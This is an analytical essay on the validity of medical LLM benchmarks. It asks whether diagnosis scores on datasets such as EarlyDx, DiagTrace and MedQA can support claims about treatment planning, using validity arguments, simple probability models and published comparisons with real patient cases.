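The datasheet also rules out using EarlyDx for clinical decision support, for deployment, or for training a model meant for clinical use. It rules out studying who should be admitted as well, because every patient in the dataset was admitted, so a model that always recommended admission would never be wrong on these visits.

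Another warning concerns the written rationales that come with the diagnoses. An LLM wrote them after seeing the correct answers, so they justify a known result. A clinician who reviewed 1,000 of them found 76% acceptable but fewer than a third fully sound. The datasheet says that people must not use them as clinical explanations, as evidence of how a model reasons or as material for teaching a model to reason. The last restriction is in tension with the paper's own experiments, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on these rationales.

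The datasheet contains nothing about treatment planning. Its ban on clinical decision support covers the use of EarlyDx in patient care. The ban doesn't clearly apply to a researcher who cites an EarlyDx score in an article as evidence that a model can plan treatment, because the researcher isn't deploying anything. The better objection to citing the score this way is that no question in EarlyDx requires a treatment as its answer.

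The reference answers are diagnoses recorded for billing. They leave out dangerous diseases that the doctors considered and ruled out, so a model that lists one loses points. An experienced clinician who worked from the same records listed 2.58 diagnoses per visit, against about 1.4 in the reference. The clinician's F1 score, which combines how many of the answers are right with how many of the right answers were given, was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model listed about 1.2 diagnoses per visit and scored 0.51, though the two scores are not strictly comparable because the clinician saw only a sample of 1,000 visits. Li and colleagues warn against taking agreement with the reference to mean that a model is clinically adequate. This matters for treatment because a model tuned to this reference learns to leave out unlikely but dangerous diseases that a doctor may have to treat.

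*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the scope of its scores more precisely. The team converted 510 case reports into lists of events, such as a scan, a blood test or a response to a drug. The model receives the patient's initial presentation and the final diagnosis, then has up to 15 turns to recover the steps that led the doctors to that diagnosis. Providing the diagnosis lets the team study how a model gathers information separately from whether it reaches the right answer.

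Wang and colleagues therefore say that the scores measure how well a model reconstructs a diagnostic path, not how well it can diagnose on its own. They add that nobody should read the scores as evidence of clinical safety, and that the benchmark is for research evaluation only, not for clinical decision support or patient care. Readers need this warning because the models made no decisions about the patient's care, yet the paper's subtitle calls DiagTrace "An Interactive Benchmark for Clinical Decision Making". On average, the four models recovered between 58% and 67% of the events they could have found. Someone who saw only the subtitle and those figures might wrongly conclude that the models make the right decision about two times in three.

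Treatments make up 10.8% of the events in DiagTrace, or about 640. A model gets credit for requesting information about the treatment a patient received, not for choosing a treatment. Models requested this information in only 6% to 24% of the cases where the report included it, depending on the model. This could mean that they neglect treatment, but it could also be a reasonable use of limited turns when the task is to explain a diagnosis.

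### Silence, exclusions and license terms

None of the statements on use for DDXPlus, EarlyDx or DiagTrace lists treatment planning as an excluded use. The clearest exclusions of treatment are the filters used to build MeDxBench and ROUNDS-Bench, but these only determine which items are included. DDXPlus has no treatment field, and its makers don't discuss whether it can be used for treatment planning. An evaluator who reports that they rule this out would be misquoting them.

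If a diagnosis dataset's makers don't say whether its scores can support claims about treatment, their silence doesn't justify such claims. They may never have thought about treatment, and they cannot foresee every claim that people will base on the scores, so whoever makes a claim has to supply the evidence for it.

License terms don't affect what a dataset's scores mean. DDXPlus has a Creative Commons license (CC BY) that lets anyone reuse and adapt it with credit, including for a project on treatment, but the dataset has no treatment field. EarlyDx is much harder to obtain because its terms protect patients' data. Researchers must hold credentials from PhysioNet, a repository for medical data, and may not pass the records on to people without them. Even without these restrictions, EarlyDx couldn't show who should be admitted. Adding patients who went home could remove that limit.

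Licenses can still limit how well others can check a claim. For MedCaseReasoning, Wu and colleagues also tested models on 302 cases they had extracted by hand from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under a personal license. They could publish the scores but not the cases.

### What a treatment question needs

EarlyDx contains only some of the patient information needed to choose a treatment. Its records have a field for the drugs a patient takes at home, for example, but none for allergies or the patient's preferences. Laboratory results from the visit itself are available for only 16% of patients, so a model often couldn't check current kidney function before choosing a dose.

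MeDxBench gives an idea of how much a typical case description leaves out. Its simulated patient answers only from the description and otherwise says "I don't know". In tests of the system that Sanghvi and colleagues built, the patient gave this reply to 58% of the doctor's questions, even though the questions were aimed at a diagnosis, which the descriptions were supposed to support. Some of the questions were probably poor, but the patient wrongly withheld information in fewer than 2% of its replies, so most of the gaps were in the descriptions.

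How a benchmark handles missing information matters more for treatment than for diagnosis. In ROUNDS-Bench, the simulated patient can respond to questions the record doesn't answer with a fixed denial, such as "The patient denies this symptom". If a treatment benchmark applied the same rule to a record that doesn't mention penicillin allergy, the model would be told that the patient has no allergy, and a plan that included penicillin would look safe. An answer of "I don't know" would signal the need for caution. DiagTrace avoids such false denials by instructing its simulated source never to turn missing information into a negative finding.

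A treatment question also needs a reference answer, and the treatment in a patient's record is a doubtful one. It shows what one team did with the drugs, skills and time it had, but not which other plans would have been acceptable or dangerous. A case report may also describe a treatment because it was unusual. Examiners would need experts to say which plans they accept for this patient and why. To test a whole plan, examiners would also need to know or specify what happened next, because a model can't show when it would change a drug if the case ends at diagnosis.

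## What must be true for a diagnosis score to support a treatment claim?

A hospital director who sees a model diagnose 90 of 100 cases correctly and concludes that it can plan treatment has made an argument with several steps, probably without noticing most of them. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks people who rely on a test to write down every claim that connects the test-taker's answers to the intended use, and then to check each one. He calls this written set of claims an interpretation-use argument. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, quote Kane's warning that an unclear argument leaves "potential for mischief". They found that researchers who test health professionals often don't write out the argument and instead report whatever evidence is at hand.

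### From answers to a decision

Kane usually illustrates his approach with four inferences, which *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains for people who assess doctors and nurses. The inferences apply to the director's argument as follows.

| Inference | General assumption | The director's version | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score captures how well the test-taker did | A point for "chlamydia" means the model identified the disease | Sound reference answers and fair grading |
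| Generalization | The score would be similar on other items of the same kind | The model would be right on about 90% of similar vignettes | Enough well-chosen items that the model has not seen before |
| Extrapolation | Test performance reflects performance on the real task | The model can write sound treatment plans for the hospital's patients | Expert ratings of its plans for such patients |
| Decision | That performance is a good reason to act | The hospital should let the model draft plans | Effects on patients, staff and costs |

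Generalization is mostly a matter of statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach to machine learning and give three conditions that are together enough for it: the test data are independent of the model, the items are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. If a model gets 90 of 100 vignettes right, its true accuracy on similar vignettes could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. With 900 right out of 1,000, the range shrinks to about 88% to 92%.

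The treatment claim depends on extrapolating from vignettes to real patients, which is a change of setting, and from naming a disease to planning care, which is a change of task. Raymond and colleagues point out that Kane meant his four inferences as examples, not as a checklist, so an evaluator can split extrapolation in two and look for evidence on each part. A study showing that the model diagnoses real patients well would support only the change of setting.

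Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others are sound, so Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to work on the weakest one. Benchmark makers tend to work on scoring and generalization, by cleaning up reference answers and adding items, but these are rarely the weak inferences when the claim is about treatment.

### The premises behind the extrapolation

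Raymond and colleagues lay out each inference using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, and people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, so Harry is presumably a British subject. The general rule is the warrant. Nationality law backs it, and it has exceptions, for instance if Harry has become an American citizen.

The director's warrant is that whoever can diagnose can generally treat. For a qualified doctor this has good backing, because medical schools teach and examine both skills and trainees write plans under supervision for years. Even so, it failed for some of the trainees that Parsons and colleagues asked about. An LLM has no such history, so the director needs evidence for several premises that the warrant bundles together:

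- The model knows which treatments suit each disease it can name.
- It adjusts the treatment to the patient's allergies, kidney function, other drugs and wishes.
- It can write out a dose, a duration, monitoring and a fallback without a list of options to choose from.
- It notices when the case description lacks a fact that the treatment depends on.
- When its diagnosis is wrong or uncertain, its plan still gives the patient some protection.
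- The hospital's patients are about as hard to diagnose and treat as the patients in the benchmark.

There are decent reasons to think a diagnosis score could be indirect evidence for some of these, but it is not direct evidence for any of them.

### Why a diagnosis score might carry over

In many illnesses, diagnosis is harder than choosing a treatment. A patient with bruises, bleeding gums and fatigue may see several doctors before one thinks of scurvy, but then the main treatment is vitamin C. A doctor who mistakes scurvy for leukemia will not cure the patient, even with the right plan for leukemia. If diagnosis were the hard part for most of a hospital's patients, a model's diagnosis score would be close to its score for choosing treatments.

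The two tasks also draw on the same knowledge. A textbook chapter on chlamydia describes the symptoms, the test, and then the treatment. LLMs learn from text of this sort, so a model that has learned to diagnose a disease has probably also learned how it is treated. Some reasoning serves both tasks too. A model that traces a patient's weakness to low potassium, and the low potassium to a diuretic, has already identified the drug to reconsider.

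Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 LLMs' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the figure was 90% for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. For people taking batteries of mental tests, it is usually 40% to 60%. Within medicine, *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports correlations above 0.9 between models' scores in cardiology, infectious disease, hematology, and lung and critical care medicine.

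These figures are consistent with the guess that the models best at diagnosis are also among the better ones at planning, but they probably overstate the correlation between any two skills. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which raises correlations in any sample that includes both. Among the four most recent models in his data, from late 2024 and 2025, the leading factor accounted for only 64% of the variance, though four models is a small sample. In *LiveMedBench*, scores in pathology and radiation oncology also correlated less strongly with those in other specialties.

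### What the score leaves out

Two models that give identical diagnoses in every case will get the same score on any diagnosis benchmark, however large or careful, even if only one of them lowers a drug's dose when the patient's kidneys are failing. The same is true of models that differ only in how they weigh benefits against harms, respond to the patient's wishes or plan monitoring, because a pure diagnosis benchmark tests none of these.

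Exam collections such as MedQA include some treatment questions, but when Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA with real clinical notes, they found that it is weighted toward diagnostic questions over treatment questions. A MedQA score therefore reflects only a limited sample of treatment questions.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this kind of problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one has also been "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit all the observations, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, "reasons well about patients" and "names diseases well in tidy vignettes" both fit a high diagnosis score, but they lead to different expectations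 when a patient needs a plan. More vignettes of the same kind can't settle which description is right. "Clinical reasoning" is the kind of broad shared label that, according to Reynolds, makes this gap easy to miss.

Cook and Hatala use a medical example to show that a test can serve one purpose and not another. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) levels in the blood are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but experts no longer widely recommend the PSA test for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. The link with cancer therefore leaves out most of what matters in deciding whether to screen. The test is still useful for following patients after treatment.

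Some evidence also shows models failing at treatment when diagnosis was not the main problem. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* describes a test of four LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude-2, on eight intensive care cases. The models received the history, laboratory values and current drugs, and had to write an improved regimen. Depending on the model, clinicians found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 medication errors per regimen, and 16.3% to 57.1% of regimens contained a life-threatening recommendation. These models are now very old, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. But a director who relied on GPT-4's good diagnosis scores in 2023 would have had no warning of these errors.

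The favorable arguments give a reason to expect some carry-over from diagnosis to treatment planning, but the unfavorable ones show that no diagnosis score can confirm it. How much this matters depends on how often the model plans well after diagnosing correctly, which a diagnosis benchmark doesn't measure.

### One diagnosis score, two very different planners

Let D mean that the model's diagnosis is correct and T that experts would accept its treatment plan. P(D) is the probability of a correct diagnosis, and P(T | D) is the probability of an acceptable plan when the diagnosis is correct. Every patient gets either a correct diagnosis or an incorrect one, so

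P(T) = P(T | D) × P(D) + P(T | not D) × (1 − P(D))

Here are two invented models with the same diagnosis score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Acceptable plans after a correct diagnosis | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Acceptable plans after a wrong diagnosis | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Calculation | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 |
| Acceptable plans overall | 0.875 | 0.325 |

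Of 1,000 patients, Model A would give 875 an acceptable plan and Model B would give 325. A better diagnosis score wouldn't help distinguish them. If both models diagnosed every patient correctly, the wrong-diagnosis term would be zero and each model's overall rate of acceptable plans would equal P(T | D), which is 0.95 for Model A and 0.35 for Model B.

If a wrong diagnosis always spoils the plan, P(T | not D) is zero and P(T) cannot exceed P(D). A model with a diagnosis score of 0.90 can then produce acceptable plans for at most 90% of patients. If a fifth of the plans after wrong diagnoses are acceptable anyway, the cap rises to 92%. The score alone sets no useful minimum, because P(T | D), the rate of acceptable plans after correct diagnoses, could in principle be zero. A useful minimum requires evidence that P(T | D) is high enough. If it is at least 0.80, for example, this model would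 produce acceptable plans for at least 72% of patients.

A diagnosis score may not cap the planning score when one treatment covers several diagnoses. The man back from Cancun has chlamydia. A model might wrongly blame *Ureaplasma*, another bacterium that can inflame the urethra, and still prescribe a week of doxycycline, which would also treat the chlamydia. Doctors rely on this overlap when they start an antibiotic that works against all the likely bacteria before the culture results are back. In a clinic with many such patients, a model might diagnose 60% correctly but write acceptable plans for 95% of the patients it diagnosed correctly and 85% of the rest. Its overall planning rate would be (0.60 × 0.95) + (0.40 × 0.85) = 0.91, far above its diagnosis score.

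It is safer to estimate both terms of the formula by having one model give a diagnosis and a plan for the same patients than to combine separate studies. Reynolds's main point is that two inferences can each have good support while the combined inference has none. The studies have to match in the system tested, the patients, the conditions, the outcome and the period, or someone has to justify the differences. Suppose an evaluator takes P(D) from a diagnosis benchmark and multiplies it by P(T | D) from a study in which examiners told the model each patient's disease and then rated its plans. Even if the model and patients are the same, the two studies don't quite match. The second study includes patients whom the model would have misdiagnosed, whereas P(T | D) covers only those it diagnoses correctly. If patients who are hard to diagnose are also hard to treat, the study will underestimate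 P(T | D).

### Assumptions about who uses the model and how

The director needs the P(D) for the hospital's own patients, under the conditions in which people would actually use the model. A benchmark score can be far from that rate. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is less badly designed benchmarks than unstated assumptions. AIhub published their shorter version for a general audience, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, in August 2026.

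The assumptions fall into two types. Task assumptions concern whether the test resembles how people will use the model, for example whether patients write the questions themselves. An evaluator can check these by collecting conversations. Outcome assumptions concern whether what the benchmark scores matches what matters afterward, such as whether patients follow the advice. Checking these requires data on what people did or what happened to them, which a better benchmark can't replace.

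Their worked example uses the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which people used an LLM to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Raman and colleagues started with the benchmark conditions and relaxed one assumption at a time:

| Conditions | Correct condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
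| Model alone, one complete description written by doctors | 95% | |
| Model alone, one message written by a user | 83% | 12 points |
| Model in a back-and-forth conversation with a user | 64% | 19 points |
| The user's own conclusion after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

About half of the 61-point gap comes from task assumptions, so a more realistic benchmark could reveal that half in advance. The remaining 30 points come from what users did with the model's answers, and people with an LLM did no better than people without one.

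Raman and colleagues found that switching to conversation lowered scores more than switching to users' own wording. They argue that practitioners may know patients are messier than vignettes without knowing which difference matters most. They acknowledge that the analysis covers a single study, that the size of each drop can depend on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions, and that some assumptions don't fit neatly into either type, so the exact split between the types shouldn't be carried over to other settings.

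Those percentages are all for naming a condition. Each scenario also had a correct "disposition", meaning which of five levels of care the person should seek, from looking after themselves at home upward. When the models were given the doctors' descriptions, with no human user involved, they averaged 95% on conditions and 56% on dispositions. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions and the worst at choosing dispositions. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because any one relevant condition counted as correct but only one disposition did. Choosing a level of care is also much simpler than planning treatment. Still, using the condition score to estimate the disposition score would have given an answer almost 40 points too high.

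By the same classification, the inference from diagnosis to treatment looks mostly like a task assumption. An evaluator can test it without putting patients at risk by asking a model for treatment plans and having experts rate them. Whether patients take the drug and get better is an outcome question, which requires a study of patients.

### Which claims a diagnosis score can help support

The most ambitious treatment claim is one of absolute competence, such as "this model writes acceptable plans for 85% of our patients". For a model like A or B, which diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and has at most a 20% chance of writing an acceptable plan after a wrong diagnosis, P(T | D), the chance of an acceptable plan after a correct diagnosis, would have to be at least 0.92. The hospital can check this only by having experts rate plans for suitable patients, and those ratings would directly give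 it P(T), the overall share of acceptable plans. Reynolds describes a similar case, in which a firm runs its own study instead of building on a benchmark. The diagnosis score would still help explain why plans fail, because a plan that fails after a wrong diagnosis needs a different fix from one that fails because of the dose.

A claim that one model plans better than another is more modest. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an encouraging precedent from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a picture. When researchers rebuilt its test set, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about absolute error rates. But both ImageNet tests involved the same task, while diagnosis and treatment planning are different tasks. Suppose one model diagnoses 90% of patients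 correctly and plans well for 70% of those, while a rival diagnoses 85% correctly and plans well for 80% of those. If each also plans well for 10% of the patients it misdiagnoses, the first plans well for 64% of all patients and the rival for 69.5%. A diagnosis ranking is good enough for drawing up a shortlist of models to test. Before relying on it for more than that, one would want to see that diagnosis and planning scores usually put models in the same order, across a fair number of models of the same generation, including some with similar scores.

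Developers often want to claim that a new version of a model is better than the last. If the model's two conditional planning rates stay fixed, a gain in diagnosis raises its overall planning rate by the gain times the difference between the two rates. A rise from 80% to 90% in correct diagnoses would add 7.5 points to Model A's planning rate but only 2.5 to Model B's. However, the update may also change the conditional rates. If it lowered Model A's P(T | D) from 0.95 to 0.85, the model's planning rate would fall from 80% to 78.5% while its diagnosis score rose by ten points. This could happen if a developer tuned the model to a diagnosis benchmark in a way that weakened its other skills. Having experts rate both versions' plans for the same set of cases would reveal this decline, provided the set was large enough to detect a change of that size.

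Diagnosis scores are most useful for showing that a model isn't ready to plan treatment. Suppose a model diagnoses only half of a hospital's patients correctly and gives acceptable plans to at most 10% of those it misdiagnoses. It can't produce acceptable plans for more than 55% of patients, even if it treats every correctly diagnosed patient perfectly. It would therefore miss an 85% standard, and experts don't have to rate all its plans to establish that. The hospital does need some evidence that a wrong diagnosis usually leads to an unacceptable plan among its patients, since a plan can be acceptable despite a wrong diagnosis, as in the doxycycline case. It also has to check that the low score reflects poor diagnosis and not a flawed test. Even an experienced clinician scored poorly against the billing records in EarlyDx, which doesn't prove that the clinician can't treat patients. The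 argument also applies only if the model has to make the diagnosis itself. If a doctor supplies the diagnosis and asks the model only for a plan, a low diagnosis score is much weaker evidence against the model.

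## Do medical benchmark scores predict performance on real patient cases?

A hospital can check how well MedQA scores predict performance on its own patients' cases by testing models on both. Alaa and colleagues did this as a proof of concept, using records from a large academic medical center. The experiment covers some treatment decisions as well as diagnoses, because the answers to some MedQA questions are drugs.

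### Matching exam questions to hospital notes

The team labeled the correct answer to each MedQA question as a drug or a diagnosis and matched it to a code in a standard medical vocabulary. For each question, they found ten progress notes that mentioned the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where doctors record what they think is wrong and what they intend to do. The answer to the question about the pregnant woman is nitrofurantoin, so the team would pair that question with ten notes that mention the drug in that section.

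The models answered the exam questions and the matched real cases. Alaa and colleagues then calculated each model's accuracy on both, along with a third figure:

α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA)

α is a model's accuracy on only the real cases matched to questions it answered correctly. Suppose there are two questions, each matched to 10 real cases. A model answers the first question correctly and gets 6 of its matched cases right, then answers the second incorrectly and gets 2 right. Its overall real-case accuracy is 8 out of 20, or 40%, but α is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

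The first three columns of figures below are the published results. The last two are our calculations from them.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Real-case accuracy | α | α minus real-case accuracy | Real-case accuracy after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
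| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Every model scored lower on the real cases, by 6 points for Llama 3 and 43 points for GPT-4. Alaa and colleagues think the answer options are a likely reason, since real notes don't include any. When they added more options to the MedQA questions, every model's accuracy fell.

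### Does a right exam answer predict a right answer on a patient?

Alaa and colleagues conclude that α is little better than overall real-case accuracy, so a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict success with similar patients. This is fair for GPT-4 and Chimera Llama, but for the other five models α is 8 to 14 points higher than overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy is also a poor baseline, because it already includes the cases matched to correctly answered questions. It is more informative to compare α with β, the accuracy on cases matched to questions the model got wrong. The published figures are enough to estimate β, because

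real-case accuracy = α × MedQA accuracy + β × (1 − MedQA accuracy)

PMY MedLlama was right on about 45% of real cases after a correct exam answer and on only about 9% after a wrong one. The 9% is β in 0.36 = 0.45 × 0.75 + β × 0.25, where 0.36 is the model's overall accuracy on real cases and 0.75 is its MedQA accuracy. The gap between the two rates is at least 27 points for four of the seven models. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, and they assume that the MedQA accuracies cover the same questions as the matched cases. Still, they suggest that for most of these models, exam answers were fairly informative about which patient cases the model would get right.

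Alaa and colleagues would expect α to approach 1 if MedQA had perfect criterion validity. But α also falls when real cases are harder than exam questions. If a model got half of the real cases right after answering the exam question correctly and none after answering it incorrectly, α would be only 0.5, even though the exam would be very informative.

### Does the better exam-taker do better on patients?

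The experiment offers little evidence that a model with a higher MedQA score will also do better on real patient cases. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between accuracy on MedQA and accuracy on the real cases modest, but we calculate it as −0.06 across the seven models, which is practically zero. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA but first on the real cases.

This is compatible with the finding about α. A model may recognize the same diseases in hospital notes as in exam questions, while the differences between models on real notes may depend on something the exam doesn't test, such as ignoring irrelevant details. But seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.73, so a strong positive correlation is still possible.

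GPT-4 also complicates the result because, as Alaa and colleagues report, it often failed to respond to the real notes. They don't report how often. If it had failed to respond to half of them and each failure counted as an error, its score of 28% would be 56% on the notes it did answer, the highest in the table. A model that doesn't answer is of little use to a hospital, but it may still have the medical knowledge. Without GPT-4, the correlation rises to 0.18 by our calculation, which is still weak.

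The preprint is also inconsistent about the ranking. The text ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA, but the table gives PMY MedLlama 0.75 and GPT-4 0.71. The text names eight models, but the table omits one of them, OpenBioLLM. These inconsistencies don't change the main point, because neither GPT-4 nor PMY MedLlama led on the real cases.

Matching by answer alone is a more serious weakness, especially for treatment. A note can mention nitrofurantoin because the doctor is starting it, stopping it or continuing a prescription from another clinic, and the patient may not resemble the pregnant woman in the exam question in any of these cases. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may not be the best measure of clinical similarity and suggest that researchers and clinicians agree on a better one. The drug in the note may also be only one of several reasonable choices. The published accuracies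 combine drugs and diagnoses, so they don't show whether MedQA predicts performance on one better than on the other.

The models are also old now. The best of the seven scored 75% on MedQA, below the average of the 61 models that Warner and colleagues tested in 2026. Three scored below the human passing score of 60%, which all fourteen models in *From Small to Large* (2026) beat. Newer models might perform much better on real notes. It may also be harder to predict which will perform best, because high scores leave less room for differences between models.

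### MedQA's mix of tasks

Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA's coverage with clinical work by sorting its questions and a set of inpatient and outpatient notes into 15 kinds of clinical scenario, including diagnosis, managing treatment, and reasoning about safety and side effects. MedQA covered a range of these scenarios but was weighted toward diagnostic questions over treatment questions. The notes contained far more medical concepts than MedQA's vignettes, and many of the concepts in the notes were irrelevant to the decision at hand.

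A model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of diagnosis and treatment questions, but a single figure doesn't show that mix. Suppose a model is right on 90% of diagnosis questions and 50% of treatment questions. It would score 82% on a test with 80% diagnosis questions and 20% treatment questions. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would score 58%.

Alaa and colleagues remark that a valid diagnosis test need not predict treatment planning, but this is a point of logic rather than a result of this experiment. They list treatment planning, along with summarizing medical texts, as an example of an unrelated task. Calling it unrelated goes too far, because diagnosis and treatment draw on much of the same knowledge. They also describe MedQA as a test of diagnostic reasoning in one place and of medical knowledge in another. If it is a test of medical knowledge, a model that scored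 high without knowing which drugs to use would be evidence against its validity.

### Studies with more models and newer ones

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) provides the main evidence in MedQA's favor. It compares models' benchmark scores with 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies. MedQA had the highest correlation with what the paper calls real-world clinical performance, at 0.59 (a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models). Its correlation was 0.80 for treatment tasks and 0.48 for overall management, which includes long-term care.

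However, much of this "real-world" performance came from material that resembles MedQA. Vignettes supplied 39% of the results, quizzes 23% and board exams 16%, and two-thirds came from multiple-choice tests. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with board exams but 0.54 with vignettes. The treatment figure is an average over only five tasks, and the average task in the dataset compared 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so an average over five such tasks is not very reliable. Kim and Yoon also estimated about 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them.

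MedQA scores were a weaker predictor in a test based on real requests for advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, with some details changed to protect the patients. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm they would do. Across 31 models, MedQA scores correlated significantly with only one of three measures, the tendency to avoid actions of uncertain benefit (0.51). They did not correlate significantly with avoiding harm or with completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. Completeness ranged from 28% to 67%, so a hospital's choice of model matters, but MedQA scores would have been little help in making it.

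The results in the team's 2026 revision, which covers 28 models, are somewhat more favorable to benchmarks. Safety rose with scores on medical-knowledge tests across the full range of models, but not among the strongest ones. MedQA may therefore be good enough to weed out weak models but not to identify the best. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) similarly describes such tests as an early signal that is not enough to establish clinical readiness.

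Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten recent models on three kinds of Chinese-language material. On 319 multiple-choice questions about treatment guidelines and other recommendations, the models scored between 0.975 and 0.997, a difference of at most seven questions. On 852 short scenarios that stated the clinical question, scores ranged from 0.292 to 0.658. On 365 scenarios built from real laboratory reports, where the model had to identify the problem without being told what it was, scores ranged from 0.182 to 0.447.

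The rank correlation between the two sets of scenarios was 0.19, with a confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.73, so ten models were again too few to settle whether the rankings agree. OpenEvidence, a medical system, came seventh on the short scenarios and first on the laboratory ones, but the team had to test it through its public website, under different conditions from the others. Scores on the guideline questions were too close together to predict anything.

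In the laboratory scenarios, the models earned an average of 77% of the points for identifying the relevant information but only 16% of those for recommending what to do. This suggests that recognizing a problem doesn't ensure a good recommendation, though some of the missing points may reflect advice that a model could have given but didn't write down. The grading was demanding, and longer answers earned more points in a separate check of two models. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the three kinds of material differ in format, grading and the information supplied, so difficulty alone may not explain the score gaps between them.

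None of these studies repeats the matching of individual exam questions to patients, so α for current models is unknown.

### Hospitals as validators

Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to do this checking routinely. Each benchmark would come with an explicit claim about what it measures. Hospitals would test that claim against their own records and publish validity scores, without having to release patient data. Benchmarks could then be ranked on a leaderboard, and developers could choose the ones endorsed by hospitals like those they hope to supply.

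This would help because privacy rules make many hospitals reluctant to share records. It would also show whether a benchmark that predicts performance well in one hospital does so in another. To validate a treatment benchmark, though, hospitals would also have to pay experts to judge the models' plans. Benchmark makers can start gathering evidence before such a system exists. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, gives full marks on one item to makers who provide even small-scale evidence that scores correlate with clinical performance.

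### Alternatives to fixed benchmarks

Some critics would rely less on benchmarks, partly because medicine changes and a fixed test gradually loses its relevance. But a benchmark can also be updated. *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that generates new diagnostic cases from existing ones, with updates planned every six months. GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy was 73.8% on the fixed tests and 67.7% on the new cases. This drop doesn't prove that GPT-5 had memorized the fixed tests, because the new cases were also deliberately harder, with traps such as a patient who suggests the wrong diagnosis.

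Other critics prefer simulated conversations, in which a model has to ask for the information it needs, or studies of clinical utility, which test whether a model improves doctors' decisions. Alaa and colleagues reply that benchmarks will probably remain the easiest way to compare new models and reproduce results. Most researchers can't install a model in a health system to study its effects. Alaa and colleagues add that simulations and changing tests are also constructed, so somebody still has to show what their scores mean.

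The reply works well against simulations, since a simulated patient who answers every question clearly might predict real consultations no better than MedQA does. It is weaker against studies of clinical utility, because a benchmark score doesn't become an adequate substitute for such a study just because the study is expensive. The position paper *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) sensibly suggests using benchmarks to help find promising models, but not to justify putting them into use. It points out that many health AI systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have brought clear clinical benefits.

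### Testing for underlying abilities

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2025), Sun, Gibbons and colleagues propose changing what evaluators measure. They argue that a single accuracy score doesn't show what kinds of errors a model makes and can't predict how it will do on a new task. For example, GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams, but LLMs taking those exams sometimes chose options that doctors must strictly avoid.

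They propose "construct-oriented evaluation", which starts by identifying the abilities behind performance. Evaluators can do this by using factor analysis to find groups of tasks on which models' scores rise and fall together. In an earlier study, three factors, which the researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling, accounted for 82% of the variation in LLMs' scores on 27 tasks. Evaluators can also start from professional standards, as Google's team did when it had patient actors and specialists rate how well AMIE communicated. Evaluators would then choose a format that suits the ability. To test empathy, they might have a model talk with an actor who has just received tragic news.

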